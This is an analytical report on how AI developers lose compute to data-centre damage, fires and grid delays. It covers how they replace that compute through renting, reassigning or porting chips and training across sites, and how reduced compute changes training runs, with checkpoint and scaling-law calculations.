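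On 30 April AWS announced that restoring normal operations in both regions would take several months. The Bahrain region was entirely unavailable, and AWS suspended billing in both. An Amazon spokesperson said the announcement about the UAE concerned the March damage, not a new attack, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* suggests that repairs might be slow because cooling systems had failed mechanically, new strikes remained possible, and chip shortages could delay replacement servers.

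On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that lost power first. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been working normally in early March. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure and promises news on the UAE "in the coming months". The next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

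In mid-November AWS still listed more than 130 services in the UAE as disrupted. It has never published the capacity of the damaged zones, so nobody outside the company can calculate the lost compute-time. MongoDB marked the incident as "resolved" on 3 September to tidy up its status page, but noted that the outage was still going on. An analyst who collected recovery times from status pages would wrongly record a six-month recovery.

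### What carries over to AI clusters

Epoch AI describes the damaged sites as non-AI data centres, so the strikes probably removed few of the world's AI chips. But they affected some AI users, because the disrupted services in both regions include Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models for customers.

An AI cluster would go through the same stages, with the same waits for permission, safe conditions and repairs. Replacing its equipment would probably take longer, because AI servers were much scarcer than ordinary ones in 2026. Servers and networking made up $5.2 billion of the $7.6 billion cost of the hypothetical 200 MW site in the section on capacity estimates, so a fire that spared the building could still destroy most of the investment.

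Restoring data should be easier for a developer than it was for AWS. AWS's customers each had to arrange their own backups, and some had none outside the region. A developer can keep copies of its models, code and training data at several sites, although the largest datasets are slow to move.

Kong's quick move is a poor guide to what an AI developer could do, because AWS had ordinary servers available in dozens of other regions, whereas few companies have a large block of idle AI chips. The Gulf case is therefore more useful for estimating how long a damaged AI site might stay closed than how soon its users would regain service.

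### Two accidental fires

War kept engineers away from the Gulf sites and caused further damage. Two accidental fires better show how recovery goes when the danger ends quickly.

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 government systems. Officials shut down more than 550 others because the cooling had stopped, and later raised the count of affected systems to 709. Staff could not immediately restart all the undamaged systems, because many depended on equipment in the burned part of the building and the machines had to be cleaned of dust and soot.

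About 27% of the 709 systems were working again 13 days after the fire, and about 95% after 40 days. The last returned at the end of December, after 95 days. If recovery was steady between those dates, the loss was equivalent to all the systems being down for about 23 days. Steady recovery over the full 95 days would have meant more than twice that loss, so judging the damage by the date of the last repair overstates it. This calculation counts every system equally, whether it served a small office or the whole country.

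The other fire, on 10 March 2021, destroyed one of four data-centre buildings at a Strasbourg site owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud and burned part of a second. The whole site lost power, and the two intact buildings came back online over the following weeks. OVHcloud never reopened the burned buildings. It moved surviving servers to other sites and, because it builds its own servers, could make thousands of replacements within weeks.

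In both fires, much of the capacity that stopped was undamaged, and most of it returned within weeks. Counting every idle server as burned would have greatly overestimated the lasting loss. An estimate based only on the initial damage would have been too low for Bahrain, where most of the region was still working in early March but was lost a few weeks later.

Some data was permanently lost in all three cases. South Korea lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because the storage system had no copy elsewhere, and some OVHcloud customers had kept their backups at the same site as the originals.

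### Replacing equipment and rebuilding

Once an operator knows what it has to replace, recovery can depend on which part takes longest to arrive. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Many smaller electrical parts arrive sooner, though a large backup generator could also take more than a year.

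These waits are for new orders. A company with many projects can instead take a transformer from an unfinished site, which speeds up the repair but delays that site. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other investment in 2026, according to Haranas, so it probably has plenty of equipment on order that it could redirect. A company with a single site would have to find a spare, rent one or wait.

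How long a developer waits for AI servers depends on whether it has already ordered them. A developer with large deliveries already coming can send them to a working building and install them within weeks. One that has to place a new order competes with other buyers for scarce memory and chips, and could wait many months.

If the building is beyond repair, construction times are the best guide to recovery time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates the typical time from project approval to first operation in ten countries.

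| Country | Approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is one of the fastest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that powering up its first phase took 13 months, and they cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 16 months from the start of construction to operation. The two figures may refer to different milestones. By contrast, the data-centre operator Colt took six years to go from buying land to opening a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai.

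If AWS had to rebuild a zone in the UAE from nothing and had started at the time of its September announcement, a 22-month build would finish in July 2028. It might finish sooner by reusing the land, the grid connection and any sound buildings. But the 22 months don't include delays caused by the war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider delays of six months to a year in their war scenarios.

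Insurance could also affect whether owners rebuild. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf costs $5 million for $100 million of protection, 19 times the price before the fighting. Their scenarios assume annual premiums of only 0.5% to 1% of the capital invested. If the 5% price is annual and an owner insured the full investment, the cost would be several times what the scenarios assume.

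### Delays without damage

A developer can also lose compute because a new site opens late, often due to delays in connecting to the grid. Texas usually connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, partly because it lets power plants connect before all transmission upgrades are finished. In August 2026, however, Texas paused grid approvals. Such a pause mainly threatens projects still waiting for approval, since chips already running keep their power. Projects that can generate their own electricity may be able to open anyway. About 30% of planned American data centres are expected to use on-site power, according to an analysis cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

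In one model, opening a year late costs a typical 100 MW American data centre an estimated $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million. A three-month delay costs about $178 million, nearly a third of the cost of a year's delay, so dividing the annual figure by twelve would understate the monthly cost of a short delay. The model relies on mostly public data and many debatable assumptions, and its comparison between delay and electricity prices is more reliable than its dollar amounts.

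If the 100 MW is IT power and the site holds GB200s, it has about 121,000 H100e. Opening a year late would then lose about 1.45 million H100e-months, the same as a year-long outage of the finished site.

A delay costs a data centre's owner much less than an outage. The owner of a delayed site still receives most of the income, only later, and may not have paid for the chips yet, since they usually arrive near the end of construction. The owner of a finished site that stops working has already bought the chips, which lose value while idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's outage could cost up to $2.4 billion in sales. The $550 million estimate is far too low for a site that was already running.

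Accepting short interruptions can help a developer avoid a long delay in connecting a data centre to the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could connect about 110 GW of new data centres if operators reduced their demand on the grid 1% of the time. Even if a site shut down completely for that 1%, it would lose less than four days of compute a year. If the arrangement let the site open one month earlier, these losses would take about eight years to offset the compute gained.

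## How developers replace lost capacity

After a disruption, a developer can often get some useful compute back long before anyone repairs the site or makes the missing chips. The substitution rate is the share of lost useful compute that the developer has replaced by a given date:

substitution rate = useful compute from substitutes ÷ useful compute lost

Useful compute here is the number of replacement chips, times the H100e of each, times their efficiency relative to the lost chips. Chips the developer had already ordered don't count as substitutes, because it would have received them anyway.

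Suppose a developer loses 100,000 GB200s during a training run and finds 100,000 H100s to replace them. The lost chips had a capacity of 253,000 H100e. Each row of the table adds one hypothetical complication to the rows above it.

| Complication | Useful compute gained | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the H100's lower speed | 100,000 H100e | 40% |
| 20,000 of the chips are at a site too poorly connected to join the run | 80,000 H100e | 32% |
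| Splitting the run between the other sites costs 4% of its speed | 76,800 H100e | 30% |
| 20,000 of the chips in the run came from the developer's own inference service | 56,800 H100e | 22% |

Someone who only counted chips would think the developer had replaced everything.

### Moving chips between research and inference

The fastest way for a developer to replace lost capacity is to reassign chips it already has. If the software is in place, staff can stop an experiment and load a finished model onto the same machines, probably within hours. Reassigning chips doesn't increase the developer's total capacity, so an analyst should calculate one substitution rate for the use that gains chips and another for the developer as a whole.

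Developers can cover a loss of inference compute from research more easily than the reverse. Anthropic spends about twice as much on research and internal use as on serving users. If its hardware is divided in the same proportion, Anthropic could replace half of its serving capacity with about a quarter of its research compute. Replacing half of its research compute would take nearly all of its serving capacity.

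Location also makes it harder to switch chips from inference to training. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that companies prefer to put inference close to users because it shortens the wait for an answer, while training can happen almost anywhere. Chips spread over many sites for inference are hard to combine into the large, tightly connected block that a training run needs.

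Developers rarely announce such moves. In April 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz claimed that scarce compute had forced OpenAI to cancel products (*The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). This is a possible example, but OpenAI could have had other reasons.

### Renting from another provider

Renting chips that are already running can also add capacity quickly. When Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for many subscribers and dropped a peak-hours restriction, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*.

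Most buyers struggled to find spare capacity in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for 64 H100s or H200s in which half the providers had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of the fleet it had at the end of 2025, it would have had to replace about 119,000 H100 equivalents.

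Both accounts can be true because Anthropic got its chips from a rival developer that was willing to give up a whole data centre, a deal that wasn't available to ordinary customers. A developer planning for outages can't count on a rival being willing to do the same when it needs help.

Rental prices are an unreliable guide to availability. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites market data showing that short-term H100 prices fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis argues that providers seldom change their posted short-term prices, so the share of chips in use is a better measure of demand. That may explain the difference, though SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it helps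 AI companies find chips to rent.

By autumn, short-term prices were rising too. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs found that AWS's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October.

Replacing a temporary loss costs more because most large providers want customers to commit for at least a year. At Nebius's October price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $970 million for three months. A one-year contract at the March price would cost about $2.06 billion, so a developer that needed the chips for only three months would pay about twice as much despite the lower hourly rate. Few providers could supply 100,000 H100s on demand at any price.

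Laws on where data is held can prevent a company from renting capacity that is available abroad, as some of AWS's Gulf customers found. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to change these laws to allow foreign backups.

### Using older chips

Older chips from the same maker need no new software, but they use more power for the same work. Fully replacing 100,000 GB200s would take 253,000 H100s and raise the IT power required from 209 MW to about 368 MW, so a building designed for the GB200s couldn't run all the H100s.

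Older chips such as H100s are better at replacing lost capacity for training models than for running them. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s can still offer the best value for some training, but large models run best on newer systems that connect many chips closely. Memory is part of the reason. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 GB. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of fast memory, so the model has to be split across servers, and the connections between servers are slower than those within one.

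SemiAnalysis also claims that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, can now produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second as the previous generation did a year earlier. Peak speed explains only a factor of about 2.5. The rest must come from things like memory, connections and a year of software improvements, some of which would help the older chips too. A previous-generation chip today should therefore produce more than a thirtieth of a Blackwell chip's output, but possibly much less than the 40% that its H100e rating implies.

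Developers have no large stock of idle older chips to draw on. AI companies are renewing their H100 contracts instead of returning the chips. Even the A100, which is about six years old, costs more to rent than it did in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

### Porting to another chip family

Moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retuning the software that runs the model. Anthropic has done this work for Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. It says it manages them as "a single, fungible pool" and that building this ability took years and significant investment, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. A developer that starts this work only after losing its chips will probably finish too late for it to help.

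Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by Mint, says that switching chips is especially hard for training and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips supports his point about training. OpenAI is now making preparations similar to Anthropic's. It has announced plans to use its own chips and, according to an unnamed source, intends to buy Google's.

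A flexible pool of chips helps a developer decide which work to stop, but it provides no spare capacity if every chip is busy. Anthropic's pool is also less varied than its list of suppliers suggests. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes at least $518 billion in commitments, including $111.1 billion for Google and about $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs. If those leases are for TPUs, more than half of the total is for a single chip family.

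Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), Anthropic signed agreements for 14.8 GW in 11 months, more than ten times its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection if one delivers late, but it can't use chips due in 2028 to replace ones that fail now.

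### Training across several sites

A developer that can't find one large block of chips may find several smaller ones. *CrossPipe* (2025) reports that a single region often can't supply a large block to a cloud customer.

The usual way to combine sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. The sites then exchange the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, and update their copies. The exchange takes roughly:

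exchange time = network delay + size of the gradients in bits ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this to an extreme case, a model with 72 trillion parameters trained at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Each batch takes nearly five seconds to process. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 quadrillion bits, which take 192 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The delay along the fibre adds 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, training would take less than 5% longer.

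Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, the same exchange would take 32 hours. Bandwidth therefore limits substitution much more than distance does, and a developer has to arrange the bandwidth in advance. Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that Microsoft says its network between AI data centres supports up to 400 terabits per second. If one training run could use all of that bandwidth, sending the gradients of a trillion-parameter model would take 0.04 seconds.

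To test training across distant sites, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at one site, then on the same number split evenly between two sites about 1,000 km apart. The split run kept over 96% of the speed. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the chips and the networking, and the test used far fewer chips than a leading developer's final training run. But Google and OpenAI have also trained models across several sites or clusters. By contrast, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study by the optical fibre maker Corning, finds that delays between sites tens to hundreds of kilometres apart can significantly reduce chip utilisation. Nvidia avoided most of that loss by sending data while the chips were still calculating, which works only if there is enough calculation to cover the delay.

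Extra chips may add very little if the connection to them is poor. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulates three sites joined by links of about 10 gigabits per second. Two planning programs left out the site with the weakest chips and worst connections, however short the delay between sites. When the delay was 50 milliseconds, one program used a single site and the other used two. The second site made training only about 14% faster.

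Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A coordinating program collects one piece of the model at a time, combines the versions from the groups that are ready, and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns.

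The team also simulated adding borrowed chips partway through a run, as if they were available only at night. The run had the extra chips for half of its total computation, so training couldn't take less than half the original time.

| Extra chips | Training time, ordinary method | Training time, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% more | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% more | 1.02 | 0.75 |
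| 300% more | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Under the ordinary method, doubling the number of chips made training slightly slower, because copying the model to the new chips and exchanging data over longer distances took time. The new method's training times match what perfect use of the extra chips would give, so the team may have calculated them rather than measured them.

The method also let two types of TPU work together, although the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. When the coordinator waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. A short, adjustable wait raised this to 100% with about the same model quality. With no wait, however, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

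These results make mixed, scattered chips look much more useful as substitutes than they did a few years ago. But the largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the team used only thousands of real chips. Nobody has published evidence that the method works for a model a hundred times larger.

### Making models cheaper to train or run

A developer can also do the same work with less compute. If a disruption removes a share *L* of its capacity, the remaining chips can do all the former work if efficiency improves by a factor of:

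1 ÷ (1 − L)

A developer that loses 20% of its compute needs to use the rest 25% more efficiently to maintain its output, and one that loses half needs to double its efficiency. Serving a smaller model can achieve this quickly, though users get worse answers. Better software can do it without reducing quality, but developing it takes engineers' time and often experiments, which use compute that the disruption has made scarcer.

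The substitution rate includes only improvements caused by the disruption, because developers routinely make their models more efficient anyway. If a developer loses a fifth of its compute, a 25% efficiency gain restores its previous capacity. But if it would have made that gain anyway, its capacity is still a fifth lower than it would have been without the disruption.

### When everyone needs the same substitute

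Estimates based on one company's outage can greatly overstate how much capacity developers could replace in a wider disruption. Suppose providers have 50,000 suitable H100e to spare. A single developer that loses 100,000 H100e can replace half of its loss. If four developers each lose that much, they can replace an average of one-eighth, and the richest may get all the spare capacity.

The cause of a disruption determines which substitutes disappear. A regional power shortage affects nearby providers together, but leaves distant sites available to customers who can legally and technically use them. A halt at TSMC would cut the supply of new Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at the same time, so software that runs on all three would give little protection. Chips already in a rival's data centre would still work, but the rival would have less reason to rent them out because it would expect to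 receive fewer new ones.

Buyers can make a shortage worse by preparing for it. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which tightens supply. AI companies also keep chips off the market by holding on to their old H100s. Each company protects itself this way but leaves fewer chips for others that suffer an outage.

Empty data-centre space is also scarce. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) puts data-centre availability at 1%, which seems to mean vacant capacity. A customer that found space would still have to get chips for it.

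### What resilience costs

An idle reserve is the simplest protection and probably the most expensive. At the one-year price from March 2026, 100,000 spare H100s would cost $2.06 billion a year. If the developer expected one three-month outage of that size every ten years, it would use the reserve 2.5% of the time. The reserve would then pay for itself only if compute during an outage were worth at least 40 times its normal price. The American Security Project explains that fully fault-tolerant designs go further and duplicate an entire site's power, cooling and AI hardware.

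Keeping reserve chips idle may be worthwhile for a government service that can't stop even for an hour. For most developers, it makes more sense to run interruptible experiments on the reserve. The chips then do useful work in normal times, and during an outage the developer delays that research to free them.

Epoch AI estimates that the network linking its 23 dispersed sites would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Real programmes can cost far more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the founder of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, though these probably cover much more than one training network. Dispersed sites also need more permits and more complicated software, and they have more network links that can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large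 campuses as long as they can find enough power for them.

The main argument against paying for resilience is that the money could buy more working compute instead. A fast-growing developer may recover from a small loss within months. If the shortage turns into a glut, substitutes will be cheap. Ken Griffin, head of the investment firm Citadel, told Bloomberg that rental prices would go "into freefall" when there was overcapacity, because chips cost little to run once bought.

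Developers have reason to pay for these substitutes in advance because they can't buy most of them during an emergency. Porting software to other chips takes years, fibre between sites has to be laid beforehand, and there may be no compute available to rent. Some of this preparation is also useful without a disruption. Moorhead argues that a customer able to use four chip families can negotiate better prices from Nvidia, and dispersed sites let a developer use more power than any single location could supply. For a large developer, these benefits make flexible software and connected sites better investments than idle chips. A small developer may not use enough compute to recover the cost of the software.

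Long contracts also protect a developer, but they make it harder to cut back. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use, according to Observer. The SpaceXAI agreements are an exception because Anthropic can cancel them, but SpaceXAI can do so just as easily. These agreements are now worth up to $120.5 billion, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026).

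## How lost compute changes model training

A developer that can't replace all the chips it has lost usually has to change its training plans. Scattered chip failures happen several times a day in any large run, and developers have built their software to cope with them. But a developer that loses a third of its chips for months has to choose between delaying the model, training a smaller one, and cutting back on research.

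### Why one failed chip can stop a run

In synchronous training, every chip processes its share of a batch of data, and the chips then exchange gradients and update the model together. No chip can start the next batch until all have finished, so one failed chip stalls the rest. The software then has to find the fault, bring in a replacement, reconnect the chips and restart the run.

It restarts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and of everything else the software needs to continue. The run loses any work done since that copy. Frequent saving reduces the loss from each failure but takes up more time itself. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the best interval, which J. W. Young first published in 1974. For each failure, a run loses on average:

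lost time = saving time × (time between failures ÷ interval) + interval ÷ 2 + recovery time

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the run has to repeat, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when:

interval = √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take about 9.5 minutes each per failure, which together is more than a tenth of the run's time, not counting recovery. If saving pauses training for only one second, because most of the copying happens in the background, the best interval is about two and a half minutes, and saving and repeated work together take about two and a half minutes per failure.

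The approximation assumes that the software detects failures quickly. Some faults corrupt the calculations without stopping them. The newest checkpoint may then be corrupt too, so developers keep several checkpoints.

Checkpoints also limit the damage from a large outage. If a site loses power for two weeks, a run there loses those two weeks plus the minutes of training since its last checkpoint, provided a copy of that checkpoint survives.

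### How often large runs fail

Meta's Llama 3 training run is the best-known example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. Faults in the chips or their high-bandwidth memory caused 220 of the unexpected interruptions. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant intervention by staff only three times. Later papers, including *TrainMover* (2024), put the time between failures at about 2.7 hours, which matches Meta's counts only if planned interruptions are included as failures.

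If chips fail independently and at the same rate, the failure rate rises in proportion to their number:

time between failures for the cluster = time between failures for one chip ÷ number of chips

Llama 3's training run averaged one failure per chip every 5.8 years, so a run on 100,000 such chips would fail about every half hour. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. They work mostly at Meta and have production data, but their figures for a job on about 32,000 chips imply a lower failure rate. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which at eight chips per server would mean one every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips.

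The frequency of failures matters because a synchronous restart at this scale takes up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting 98,000 chips alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. If each restart takes the full 10 minutes, a run that fails every 18 minutes is training only 44% of the time, compared with 80% for a run that fails every 50 minutes.

To avoid these stops, Salpekar and colleagues divide the run into replicas, each with a full copy of the model on thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. They tested this with 12 replicas on 98,000 H100s and calculated that it would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. The 80% figure assumes that each failure stalls training for three minutes. In the test, training stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which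 would give about 72%. The team later fixed two causes of delay that accounted for 90 seconds, but had not yet repeated the test.

Google uses a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training run for that model continued on fewer chips while the failed ones recovered, so each interruption delayed it by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks during debugging, so about 89% of the time went to new progress.

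ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backups on other machines in the same job so that a restart doesn't wait for remote storage (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). This works well when a few machines fail, but a site-wide outage could make the backups unavailable too.

| Run | Chips | Effective training time | Basis |
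|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | 54 days of training |
| ByteDance job | 9,600 | 97% | three-month job |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% | whole run |
| Meta job | about 32,000 | 95 to 97% | recurring job |
| Meta, synchronous restart | 100,000 | 44% | calculation |
| Meta, separate replicas | 100,000 | 80% | calculation based on one short test |

The rows don't all count lost time in the same way, so small differences between them mean little. The calculated figures for 100,000 chips are also much less certain than the measured ones.

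Evidence on even larger runs comes only from simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 2.4 million chips and finds that splitting them into 16 independent groups raises the share of time spent on useful training from 40% to 86%. It assumes each chip fails once a year, several times as often as Llama 3's chips did.

Many failures can be fixed without new hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites one study of 19 large ByteDance jobs, in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, and another of 256 chips, in which it fixed 73%. The hardest faults to deal with are often those that produce no error message. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than eight hours running tests to find machines that were silently making calculation errors.

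### Run time with fewer chips

A longer-lasting loss of chips reduces the speed of the whole run. The basic formula is:

run time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 84 days on 100,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed. With 30% fewer chips, it takes about 119 days, or 43% longer.

Utilisation here covers only the time when the run is working, so the 84 days exclude time lost to failures. Dividing by the effective share of training time raises the total to 104 days at a share of 80%, and to 190 days at 44%. Poor fault tolerance can therefore delay a model more than losing 30% of the chips.

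The 35% figure also assumes that most of the training uses 8-bit arithmetic. Llama 3's training reached about 41% of the 16-bit peak, which is about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Meta's test on 98,000 chips reached 23%. At 23%, the run would take about 129 days with all its chips and 184 days with 30% fewer, so the delay would be 55 days instead of 36.

A developer may also be unable to use every remaining chip. Each replica in Meta's test needed 8,192 chips. After a 30% loss, the remaining chips could run only eight of the 12 replicas, so the run would lose a third of its speed unless engineers rearranged it.

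Continuing training with fewer replicas probably does little harm to the model. Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at a time, sometimes for thousands of steps, while training small models on 256 chips. They saw no clear difference in final quality, though they acknowledge the result might not hold at full scale.

### Longer, smaller or later

Suppose the developer loses 30,000 of its 100,000 chips just before the 84-day run begins, and expects them back in 60 days.

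| Choice | Finishes on | Operations in the run | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, never add chips | day 119 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 36 days |
| Start now, add the chips when they return | day 102 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 18 days |
| Wait for the chips | day 144 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 days, though the other 70,000 chips are free until then |
| Run a smaller job | day 84 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | some model quality |
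| Take 30,000 chips from experiments | day 84 | 5 × 10²⁶ | research for later models |

If the missing chips can join partway through, starting immediately delays the model by the share of chips lost times the time until they return, here 0.3 × 60 = 18 days. Waiting delays it by the full 60 days. A developer would have reason to wait only if the remaining chips couldn't support the run, or if it had a more valuable use for them in the meantime. A loss later in the run causes a shorter delay. If the chips fail permanently halfway through, the model is about 18 days late.

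Taking chips from experiments to replace those lost from a training run disrupts research more when the run uses a larger share of the fleet. If a run uses between a fifth and a half of the fleet, as GPT-4.5's probably did, replacing 30% of its chips would take between 7.5% and 30% of the chips outside the run, assuming the disruption spared those chips and they can connect to the run. I expect most developers would do this after a moderate loss, because it keeps the main model on schedule and affects only later research.

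### How much the loss of compute shows

Running a smaller job looks surprisingly cheap by the usual measure. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a well-known formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

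loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Developers can use this formula to find the best model size and amount of data for a given amount of compute.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 1.8643 |
| 30% less, planned from the start | 1.9 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8674 |
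| 30% less, same model with less data | 2.3 trillion | 25 trillion | 1.8675 |

Cutting compute by 30% raises the predicted loss by only 0.003, or less than 0.2%. The last two rows are almost the same, so a developer that loses chips mid-run, when the model's size is fixed, should do about as well by training on less data. It would also have to adjust the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model and normally falls on a schedule planned in advance.

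Most of the predicted loss is a floor of 1.8172 that no amount of compute can remove. The part above the floor rises by about 6.6%. This estimate applies the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, which had at most about 16 billion parameters. The original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, give an increase in loss of 0.0045 instead of 0.003, which is still small.

### Why loss does not settle capability

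A tiny change in loss may still affect what a model can do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. If each step succeeds independently with 99% probability, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, that rises to 138 steps. Nobody knows how a given loss translates into errors per step. If errors rose by the same 6.6% as the reducible part of the loss, the 69 steps would fall to about 65, which users might not notice. Real models' steps also aren't independent, partly because the models sometimes correct their mistakes.

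Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases examined, and that minor changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same. A developer that shrinks its own planned run keeps roughly the same data, so loss is a better guide to capability in that case than in a comparison between two companies.

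A 30% cut in compute has a small effect even though compute is important in general. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, but the training compute of those models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it covers. On a logarithmic scale, a 30% cut reverses about 4% of that increase.

The value of a small gain also depends on how the model is used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates the gap in loss between two models from how much that gap matters, which can differ between tasks and users. A slightly weaker model may be just as useful for summarising emails, yet fail at a research problem that the planned model would only just have solved.

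### What reinforcement learning changes

The loss formula covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Compute for this stage has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

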